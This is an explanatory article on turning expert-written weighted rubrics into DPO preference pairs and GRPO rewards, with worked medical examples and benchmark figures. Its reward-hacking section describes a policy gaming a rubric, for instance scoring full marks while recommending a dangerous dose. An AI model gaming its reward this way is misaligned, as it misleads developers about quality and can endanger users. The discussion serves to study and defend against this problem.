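# Training Language Models with Expert-Written, Weighted Rubrics: Preference Pairs for DPO and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning

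## What a weighted rubric is and what it replaces

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns to imitate examples of good answers, and then improves through feedback on its own answers. A weighted rubric is one source of that feedback. It lists the criteria for a good answer to one prompt and gives each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. A second language model grades answers against the rubric, and developers use the grades to train the first model, which researchers call the policy.

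In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits such automatic checks with much of the recent progress in both fields, and identifies the lack of easily verifiable answers elsewhere as the obstacle to going further. Suppose someone asks, "My father takes warfarin and has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so a good reply advises against ibuprofen, offers another painkiller, and explains when a headache in such a patient is an emergency. Many differently worded replies do all this well, and many others do one part well and another badly. A program therefore can't grade such a reply, or a legal memo, by matching it to a single correct text.

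### The older solution: a preference model

The usual workaround has been to have people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A preference model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to give the marked answer the higher number. Once trained, it can score any answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

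Scores and choices are usually linked by the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that also serves to rank chess players. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use for answers, it reads:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If one reply to the warfarin question scores 1.5 and another scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73% because the formula uses only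 the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Developers fit the model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the reply the person chose and $y_l$ is the other. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second, so the model is corrected more in the second case.

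The resulting score is often criticised as opaque. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the data. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and even when a developer publishes them, nobody can summarise their combined effect. Labels can also reflect standards that nobody intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who, when ranking replies about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A preference model trained on those rankings could learn the same preference, and the single number it outputs would not reveal it.

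Recovering the reasons afterwards is hard. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the behaviour that made a reward model score one answer above another, then tested each explanation by rewriting the answers. If the explanation was right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer should lower its score. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Explanations from models trained with the best version of the paper's method passed both 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting rather than wrong explanations. Even so, developers have to guess much of the time at why a preference model scores an answer highly.

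### Criteria, weights and a judge

With a rubric, the reasons come first. A doctor might write this one for the warfarin question:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because, with warfarin, it raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Says to seek urgent care if the headache is sudden or severe, or follows a fall | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative | 2 |
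| Advises stopping warfarin without asking a doctor | −4 |

Each criterion is one checkable statement about an answer. The first is an essential criterion: it has a high weight, and an answer that fails it is unacceptable whatever else it gets right. The last is a pitfall criterion, which describes an error to avoid, and here its weight is negative. (Some developers phrase pitfalls the other way round, as "avoids advising...", and give them positive weights.)

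The judge is the language model that grades an answer against the rubric; some papers call it a verifier or a grader. It marks each criterion as met or not met, and in some designs it can also give partial credit. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), for example, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a model-written rubric.

The rubric score combines the verdicts into a single number. A simple rule is to add the weights of the criteria that hold and divide by the total of the positive weights, which is 10 here. A reply that warns against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but omits the emergency advice, gets partial credit, with a score of 0.7. If the same reply also advised stopping warfarin, it would score 0.3. A developer can look up which criteria lowered the score, and a doctor who disagrees with a weight can change it.

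*Autorubric* (2026) points out that rubric rewards are interpretable but, unlike test suite results, not deterministically verifiable. The judge still has to interpret a reply to decide whether it "advises against ibuprofen", and that judgment can be wrong.

### Two ways to train on the score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for that goal reveals the reward behind it. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes that answer than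 the reference model does. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate preference model. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

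The chosen answer is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The frozen reference model gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

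At the start, the two models give each answer the same probability, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

This formula does not include the rubric score, so DPO treats a pair whose answers scored 1.0 and 0.0 the same as a pair that scored 0.8 and 0.7. The experts' weights therefore affect only which pairs are selected and which answer in each pair is labelled as chosen. The margin, the difference in rubric score between the chosen and rejected answers, matters only if the developer uses it to select pairs. DPO needs only a fixed set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers, so the judge can finish its work before training begins.

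Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the score directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the method computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage therefore measures how many standard deviations an answer's reward lies above or below the average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from the reference model. PPO, the older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

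If four replies to the warfarin question have rubric scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Partial credit is useful here because under an all-or-nothing test all four replies would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

The two middling replies also show a weakness of adding up points. One may contain only the warning about ibuprofen. The other may give the emergency advice and suggest paracetamol but omit the warning. Both score 0.5, even though the omission makes the second reply unacceptable. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object more generally that quite different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward.

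GRPO needs no labelled answers, only prompts and a way to score fresh samples throughout training. With rubrics, the judge does the scoring, and the number of verdicts grows quickly. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question. At that rate, a judge that graded the four warfarin criteria separately would return 256 verdicts each time the prompt came up.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, the thing it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which the developer cares about, and calls the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose their actions with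 some randomness), this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against reward hacking, but it does not predict that a given training run will go wrong, because a real run visits few of the possible policies.

A rubric is easier to read than a preference model, but both are proxies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, not to have the quality that the rubric approximates. For example, a reply could meet all three positive criteria for the warfarin question, then recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol, and still score 1.0 because no criterion mentions doses. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, from November 2026, still starts from the premise that training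 on a rubric that never changes leads to reward hacking.

### From written principles to training rewards

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and adapts their levels of detail to language models. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric, such as the warfarin rubric, reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

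In language-model training, the use of written criteria began with fixed principles. For Constitutional AI, in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language and had a model decide which of two answers better followed one of them. These decisions replaced human labels for harmlessness, but they were used to train a preference model, so the policy still received a single unexplained number. Mu and colleagues objected that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Their Rule Based Rewards, from 2024, broke OpenAI's safety policy into narrow propositions, for instance that a refusal contains a short apology or that it does not judge the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition held. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a weighted sum of features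 built from these estimates directly to the preference model's score. This method was close to a weighted rubric, but its rules covered types of request rather than single prompts, and an algorithm fitted the weights.

Expert-written rubrics for individual prompts first became prominent in evaluation. HealthBench, the 2025 benchmark on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models, pairs 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution as a Bayesian prior over what matters in any answer, and a rubric as that prior updated for a specific prompt.

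Within months, researchers were also using rubrics in training. In July 2025, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turned weighted checklists into preference pairs for DPO, and *Rubrics as Rewards* used rubric scores as the reward in GRPO. Language models, not experts, wrote the checklists and most of the rubrics. By February 2026 the method had been used to train a released open model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose developers trained its report writing with a rubric-based judge that marks each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Training on experts' criteria has stayed smaller in scale. *Autorubric* used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, kept a fifth of the prompts for validation, and raised the mean rubric score on them from 0.756 to 0.795. It also used those validation prompts to pick the best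 checkpoint, which inflates the result somewhat.

### The procedure in order

Details vary from one project to the next, but the work runs in roughly this sequence:

1. Experts write a rubric for each training prompt and give every criterion a weight.
2. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
3. The judge grades every answer against every criterion, ideally after a check of its verdicts against those of experts.
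4. A fixed rule combines the verdicts and weights into one rubric score per answer.
5. For DPO, the developer selects pairs with a clear difference in score, labels the better answer chosen and the other rejected, and trains on the finished set. For GRPO, the scores become advantages, the policy takes a small step, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with fresh answers.
6. Experts, or judges that played no part in training, compare the new policy with the old one and look for gains in rubric score that they cannot see in the answers.
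7. The developer repairs the rubric, the judge or the training settings where gaming appears, and runs the training again.

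## Writing the rubric: experts, criteria and weights

The most detailed public accounts of experts writing rubrics come from three benchmarks. These are meant for testing models rather than training them, but writing a rubric is the same work for both purposes. HealthBench covers medical conversations. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, covers legal and financial questions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

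| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubrics | Prompts | Criteria | Average per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | 10 |
| PRBench | 182 legal and finance professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 |
| ProfBench | 38 scientists and business professionals | 80 | 2,448 | 31 |

Rubrics grow with the task. A HealthBench answer is one reply in a conversation, while a ProfBench answer is a report of several pages.

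### Recruiting the experts

HealthBench drew its physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree for the legal questions and, for the financial ones, a master's degree, the CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. In the sciences, Wang and colleagues generally looked for a doctorate from a leading university, and in business, for several years at a consulting firm or bank. Akyürek's and Wang's teams also tested candidates before they started, since a credential doesn't show that someone can write a usable criterion.

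In both PRBench and ProfBench, the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric. The PRBench experts supplied questions that they or their clients would ask, and the ProfBench experts supplied tasks they might hand to a junior colleague. Someone who has handled such a question at work has a fair idea of what a weak answer leaves out. ProfBench also limited each person to five tasks, to keep the tasks varied, and banned language models at every stage.

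Each ProfBench task took experts 10 to 20 hours, which covered writing the prompt and rubric and grading three answers. At that rate, a training set of 20,000 prompts, the size Gunjal and colleagues used in medicine, would take 200,000 to 400,000 hours. Shorter prompts need less time, but the hours required largely explain why models have written most training rubrics so far. Experts still write rubrics where errors are especially harmful. For example, clinicians wrote the 718 conversations and the rubrics for DistressBench, which Scale Labs released in October 2026 to test how models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm.

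### Splitting a good answer into criteria

The expert works out what a perfect answer would contain, then breaks that answer into criteria. Akyürek and colleagues wanted each criterion to be correct, and objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Each criterion should also be atomic (it tests one thing) and self-contained (it includes everything a judge needs to apply it). Together, the criteria should cover every aspect of a perfect answer without overlapping, so that a model isn't penalized twice for one mistake.

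Criteria most need to be self-contained when the judge sees very little else. In ProfBench, the judge receives the answer and a single criterion, without the original prompt, so it could not apply a criterion like "Gives the correct pH". A real criterion from the chemistry set states the value and the tolerance, 9.05 ± 0.05. Experts also make this mistake. A ProfBench reviewer sent back a physics rubric because several criteria used variables that only earlier criteria had defined.

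Atomicity is harder to maintain. In one published PRBench rubric, for a question about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum, a 10-point criterion requires an answer to name all four steps to take after an early warning. An answer that names only three gets no points. Another criterion in the same rubric also contains a list, but the expert deliberately set a threshold, so naming any two of the six payment tactics is enough.

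Experts draw pitfalls from their knowledge of how answers go wrong. Akyürek and colleagues had their experts word every criterion as something present in the answer, and give the criterion a negative weight if that thing was undesirable. For example, "The response discusses IRC Section 355" has a negative weight for a question to which that part of the US tax code is irrelevant.

### A rubric for a dose of bicarbonate

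A rubric from RaR-Medicine, the public medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released, breaks several of these rules. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Metabolic acidosis is a condition in which the blood becomes too acidic for reasons other than poor breathing. His blood has a pH of 7.05, a carbon dioxide pressure (PCO₂) of 15 mmHg and a bicarbonate level of 5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). His base deficit, a measure of how much base the blood lacks, is 40 mEq/L.

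The dataset's reference answer multiplies the base deficit by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq for a full correction. It then recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not a doctor, wrote the rubric from this reference answer. Slightly shortened, it reads:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: identifies and applies base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
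| Safe dose: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Reason for partial correction: explains that a partial dose avoids the complications of rapid overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Calculation steps: shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq before noting the lower dose for safety | Important | 3 |
| Patient data: accurately uses the weight of 65 kg and the pH, PCO₂ and bicarbonate values | Important | 3 |
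| Base deficit: says that it indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | Optional | 2 |
| Overcorrection: does not mention the risks of rapid correction if only the full calculated amount is given | Pitfall | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 22.

The patient-data criterion bundles four facts. If a reply uses the weight, the pH and the bicarbonate level but ignores the PCO₂, the judge must either award 3 points for an incomplete answer or withhold all 3 from a mostly complete one. Different judges will choose differently. Simply splitting the item into four criteria of weight 3 would create a new problem, because background data would then count for 12 points and the two essential criteria together for 10. The expert has to divide the weight as well. The calculation already tests the 65 kg, so three criteria are enough:

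| Rewritten criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that a pH of 7.05 is dangerously low (normal is about 7.35 to 7.45) | 1 |
| States that a bicarbonate level of 5 mEq/L is far below normal (about 22 to 26) | 1 |
| Explains that a PCO₂ of 15 mmHg (normal is about 35 to 45) means he is breathing hard to compensate | 1 |

With the normal ranges written in, a judge needs no medical knowledge to apply them.

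Other flaws are harder to fix by rewording. The formula and the calculation steps overlap, so a reply can lose 8 points for one multiplication error. "About 150 mEq" has no stated tolerance, so a judge has to guess whether 200 would pass. The figure comes from one reference answer, so a reply with good reasons for a different first dose fails an essential criterion. If the reference answer is wrong, the model will learn the error in training.

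The pitfall is the weakest item. A doctor would fear giving all 780 mEq in four hours, yet the rubric deducts only 1 point for it, and only if the reply doesn't mention the risks. A reply that applies the formula, uses the patient's data and recommends the full dose without a warning earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points, a score of 0.32. A reply that says only "give about 150 mEq over four hours" earns 5 points, or 0.23, so the dangerous reply scores higher. If the pitfall read "recommends giving the full 780 mEq in the first four hours" and carried a weight of −10, the dangerous reply would fall to −2 points and rank below the other.

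The wording of a pitfall must also match the sign of its weight. The bicarbonate pitfall describes making the error, so a negative weight makes sense. But a chemistry rubric in the companion set, RaR-Science, includes a criterion that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, also with a negative weight, −1. Read literally, an answer that avoids the assumption loses a point. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with weighted sums, they replaced the numbers with one fixed value per label and gave pitfalls +0.9, assuming that each described avoiding an error. Under that rule, the bicarbonate pitfall would reward the error. A second reader with a list of such checks could catch these mismatches in minutes.

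### Setting the weights

Because people are inconsistent when they pick numbers from a long scale, the PRBench experts first chose one of six levels and then a number within it. An answer fails if it doesn't meet a "critically important" criterion, worth 8 to 10 points. Criteria worth 4 to 7 make an answer materially better, but an answer can be acceptable without them, and those worth 1 to 3 are optional extras. Three negative levels mirror these, down to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical. On this scale, the two "essential" bicarbonate criteria, at 5 points each, would count as useful but not required.

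ProfBench's experts used four labels, marking 23% of criteria as critical, 50% as major, 24% as minor and 3% as additional. Most criteria were therefore critical or major, as one might expect, since the experts had little reason to write criteria they thought unimportant.

It is unclear how much careful weighting matters in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from rubrics generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, the trained policy scored 38.8% on a held-out part of HealthBench, against 37.2% with the labels. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%. In that experiment, including the less important criteria helped more than labeling criteria by importance. But those labels came from a model, and nobody has published the same comparison with experts' weights. The bicarbonate example suggests that weights matter most for rare and dangerous errors,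 which barely affect an average score.

### A second expert

For PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each prompt and its rubric, and an automatic check tested for breaches of the writing rules. Another group of experts, who had not written the tasks, then marked every criterion as valid or not and accepted 93.9%. Each rubric has about 18 criteria, so on average about one per rubric was disputed.

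ProfBench reviewers flagged 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. That figure counts objections during editing, while the PRBench figure measures what was left afterward, so comparing them doesn't show that ProfBench's authors were worse. If anything, the 41.4% shows how much editing a qualified person's first draft can need.

Experts can accept a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two experts who graded answers to 101 PRBench tasks reached a kappa of 0.589. On 1,127 ProfBench verdicts, agreement was 0.912. Part of the gap is probably because many ProfBench criteria require a specific number or fact, whereas with a legal criterion the grader must more often judge whether an explanation is good enough. Low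 agreement between experts is a reason to rewrite a criterion before training a model on it.

None of these checks detects missing criteria. A reviewer who accepts or rejects each item can approve a rubric whose criteria are all valid but which omits the most important one. To find gaps, the second expert would have to answer the question, or at least outline an answer, before reading the rubric.

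### Does expert authorship pay?

In the most direct test, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, changing only the source of the rubrics, and evaluated it on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model generated from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics generated without reference answers.

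The difference between the first two is too small to mean anything. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but in another of its comparisons, a policy trained on what seems to be the same kind of rubric, written by o3-mini with reference answers, scored 37.2%. Two scores for nearly the same training setup therefore differ by 1.3 points, more than the 1.1 points between the physician-written and model-written rubrics.

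A tie is still surprising, because HealthBench grades answers against physicians' rubrics, which favoured the policy trained on such rubrics. Two features of the set-up may have hidden an advantage. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up marks for each criterion using the physicians' exact weights. And a policy with 7 billion parameters may be too weak for the finer points of a rubric to make much difference.

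The generated rubrics still drew on expert knowledge, because practitioners had approved HealthBench's reference answers, so the result also doesn't show that expertise is unnecessary. The model turned each good answer into a list of criteria. This step was well worth doing, since a policy trained simply to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%. A developer with limited expert time might do better to have doctors write or correct one good answer per prompt and let a model draft the criteria.

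How much the score drops when rubrics are written without reference answers is less certain than the 32.0% result suggests. In another comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, about level with the physicians' rubrics, while those from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. A stronger model may be able to produce much of the reference answer's content itself. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current ones.

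### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Medical answers have facts to check, but a generated rubric for writing can fail completely, as researchers at Meta found in September 2026. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the experiments. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Model judges then compared the two and preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the section, the machine's version scored higher every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and penalised authors for deliberate omissions, so a policy trained on such a rubric would learn to write worse introductions.

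*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the Meta paper that followed in October, addresses this problem by fitting the rubrics to expert text. It presents the approach as a way to make AI research agents communicate better. Experts supply examples of good work, and a model writes the criteria. The researchers collected passages by human experts, generated rival versions, and revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages scored higher. In a first trial on 52 sections, the expert passages from five held-out papers initially scored 4.2 points below the generated versions. After seven rounds of revision, they scored 2.76 points above them. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting rubrics.

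The trained model scored 9.60 on the fitted rubrics, on a scale where the human originals score 10. There is much less evidence from human readers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers of short stories preferred the trained model by 19 to 1. These margins are very unlikely to be due to chance, but there were only 38 judgements, and 18 came from researchers rating versions of their own papers. The comparisons also didn't include the experts' originals, so they don't show that the writing reached expert level. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training.

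Revising a rubric until human text wins is also somewhat circular. Human text may win because the criteria now capture good judgement, or because they reward some harmless habit that human authors have and models lack. Testing on held-out papers doesn't separate the two explanations, since human authors have the same habits there, but an expert who reads the final criteria could.

### Criteria from contrasts

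Meta's method finds rubric criteria by comparing good text with worse text. OpenRubrics applies the same idea to human comparisons of the kind used to train preference models. A model reads the prompt, the answers and the labels, then writes criteria that explain the choices. As the blog post *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the contrast forces the model to name what separates good answers from bad ones. Without it, models tend to write generic criteria, such as "the response is clear and accurate", that nearly every answer meets.

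A filter then removes rubrics that fail to reproduce the human labels. If there are $M$ answers to a prompt, they form $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. A judge uses the new rubric to predict the better answer in each pair, and the rubric's accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(a,b) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\ell}_{ab} = \ell_{ab}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $\ell_{ab}$ is the human label for answers $a$ and $b$, and $\hat{\ell}_{ab}$ is the rubric's prediction. The term in brackets equals 1 when the label and prediction match and 0 otherwise. Four answers give six pairs, and a rubric that predicts three of them correctly does no better than a coin flip.

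The method can find only the requirements on which the sampled answers differ. Suppose one reply to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq and another 780, and both apply the formula correctly. Comparing them yields a criterion about the dose but none about the formula. If neither reply says to repeat the blood tests after the first dose, the rubric will omit that too, though a doctor might well have put it near the top. The filter can't detect the omission, because the rubric still predicts every label correctly.

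Such gaps may do little harm at first, because a criterion that every answer meets, or that every answer fails, leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged. But as training changes the policy, it may stop stating the formula, and the rubric has no criterion to penalise the omission. The labels can also introduce errors. A contrastive rubric can turn a habit of the annotators, such as the preference for US hotline numbers at OpenAI, into a criterion that passes the filter, although the criterion is written in plain words, so someone can find and remove it.

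Some methods for generating rubrics now check for gaps directly. *Rubricon* (2026) selects the drafts that best distinguish between answers, adds criteria where coverage is thin and deletes misleading ones, all without new human data. It can also start from rubrics that people wrote. It still recommends that experts review every generated rubric, partly because the flaws in answers become subtler as models improve. Editing a draft takes far less time than writing a rubric from scratch, but the expert may correct the listed criteria without thinking of missing ones. ProfBench avoided this risk by banning language models. A simple precaution is to have the expert note, before opening the draft, the worst mistakes an answer could contain.

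## Grading a response and combining the verdicts into one score

Once experts have written the rubric, a developer has to decide how the judge applies it and which formula combines the verdicts. These choices can change which of two answers ranks higher.

### How the judge works through a rubric

The judge can grade each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call. In a joint call, the verdict on one criterion may depend on the others, an effect that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. For instance, a judge that has just credited an answer with the bicarbonate formula may be more likely to credit the calculation steps too. In *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges, separate calls gave more accurate verdicts, probably because judges overlook items in a long list. Judges also did better when they reasoned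 before each verdict.

Both improvements cost money. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. Grading that many answers on the seven bicarbonate criteria takes 112 calls if each criterion is judged separately, or 16 if all seven are judged together. When Yazdani and colleagues trained with one verdict per criterion, judging took longer than any other stage, including generating the answers.

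The next choice is between yes-or-no verdicts and graded ones. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, grades based on yes-or-no criteria agree best with experts' grades, but coarse labels discard information. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation between judges of 0.983 on questions with a single two-level criterion and 0.953 on those with three or more levels, where 1 means perfect agreement. The questions differed, so harder material may explain some of the gap.

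A developer can also get a fraction out of a yes-or-no question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so software can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly:

$$D = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A positive $D$ means that the judge leans towards yes, and $\sigma(D)$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge to rank groups of four answers. Raw values of $D$ put the whole group in the right order 75% of the time. Rounding each value to yes or no cut that to 31%, largely because many answers then tied. With a stronger 27-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 85% and 63%. A $\sigma(D)$ of 0.9 means the judge is fairly sure that an answer meets the criterion. It does not measure how much of the criterion the answer meets.

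A judge can also give different verdicts when it grades the same item twice. The simplest remedy is to average several verdicts, but the extra calls may not be worthwhile with a strong judge. Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on each item, and a single verdict differed from the majority 1.27% of the time, which means that about 4% of items produced a split vote. Averaging also doesn't correct consistent errors, because a judge that misreads "about 150 mEq" will probably misread it every time.

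The judge should check some criteria by running code instead of by reading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built ReVeR, in which one small model writes a rubric from the prompt alone and another grades answers with the help of code. The judge reads one answer and the whole rubric, then writes and runs a Python program for whatever a computer can check, such as word counts, forbidden terms, formats and arithmetic. It may run up to three programs per answer, so it can repair one that fails. A mandatory requirement counts as failed if there isn't enough evidence that the answer meets it. The judge learned to do this from a larger model's worked examples, 58.9% of which ran a program. For the bicarbonate question, code could confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, but the judge would still have to read the answer to decide whether it explains why a partial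 dose is safer.

### How well small judges do

Separate calls, reasoning and repetition all multiply the compute needed for grading, which makes small judges appealing. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much accuracy is lost by using them. Their dataset PointRubric, from August 2026, has 1,042 questions, each with four answers and a rubric of two hard requirements and four softer qualities. Models wrote the rubrics, which derive from OpenRubrics. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the reference verdict for each of the 25,008 pairs of answer and criterion. Members of the research team checked 600 of these verdicts and agreed with 90.9%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned soft criteria such as completeness and clarity.

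The researchers extracted verdicts from the same Qwen3 models in three ways. They had the model write its verdict, compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and used a probe. The probe was a simple classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal activations.

| Judge and test set | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, PointRubric | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
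| 8 billion parameters, PointRubric | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, RaR-Science | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 8 billion parameters, RaR-Science | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The PointRubric figures are weighted shares of correct verdicts. The RaR-Science figures are macro-F1 scores, which give met and unmet criteria equal importance, so a judge can't do well by always returning the more common verdict. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model evidently contains much of the information needed for grading, although it often writes the wrong verdict. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model on such verdicts too, its written verdicts scored 0.902 on PointRubric, better than the probe, but only 0.708 on RaR-Science.

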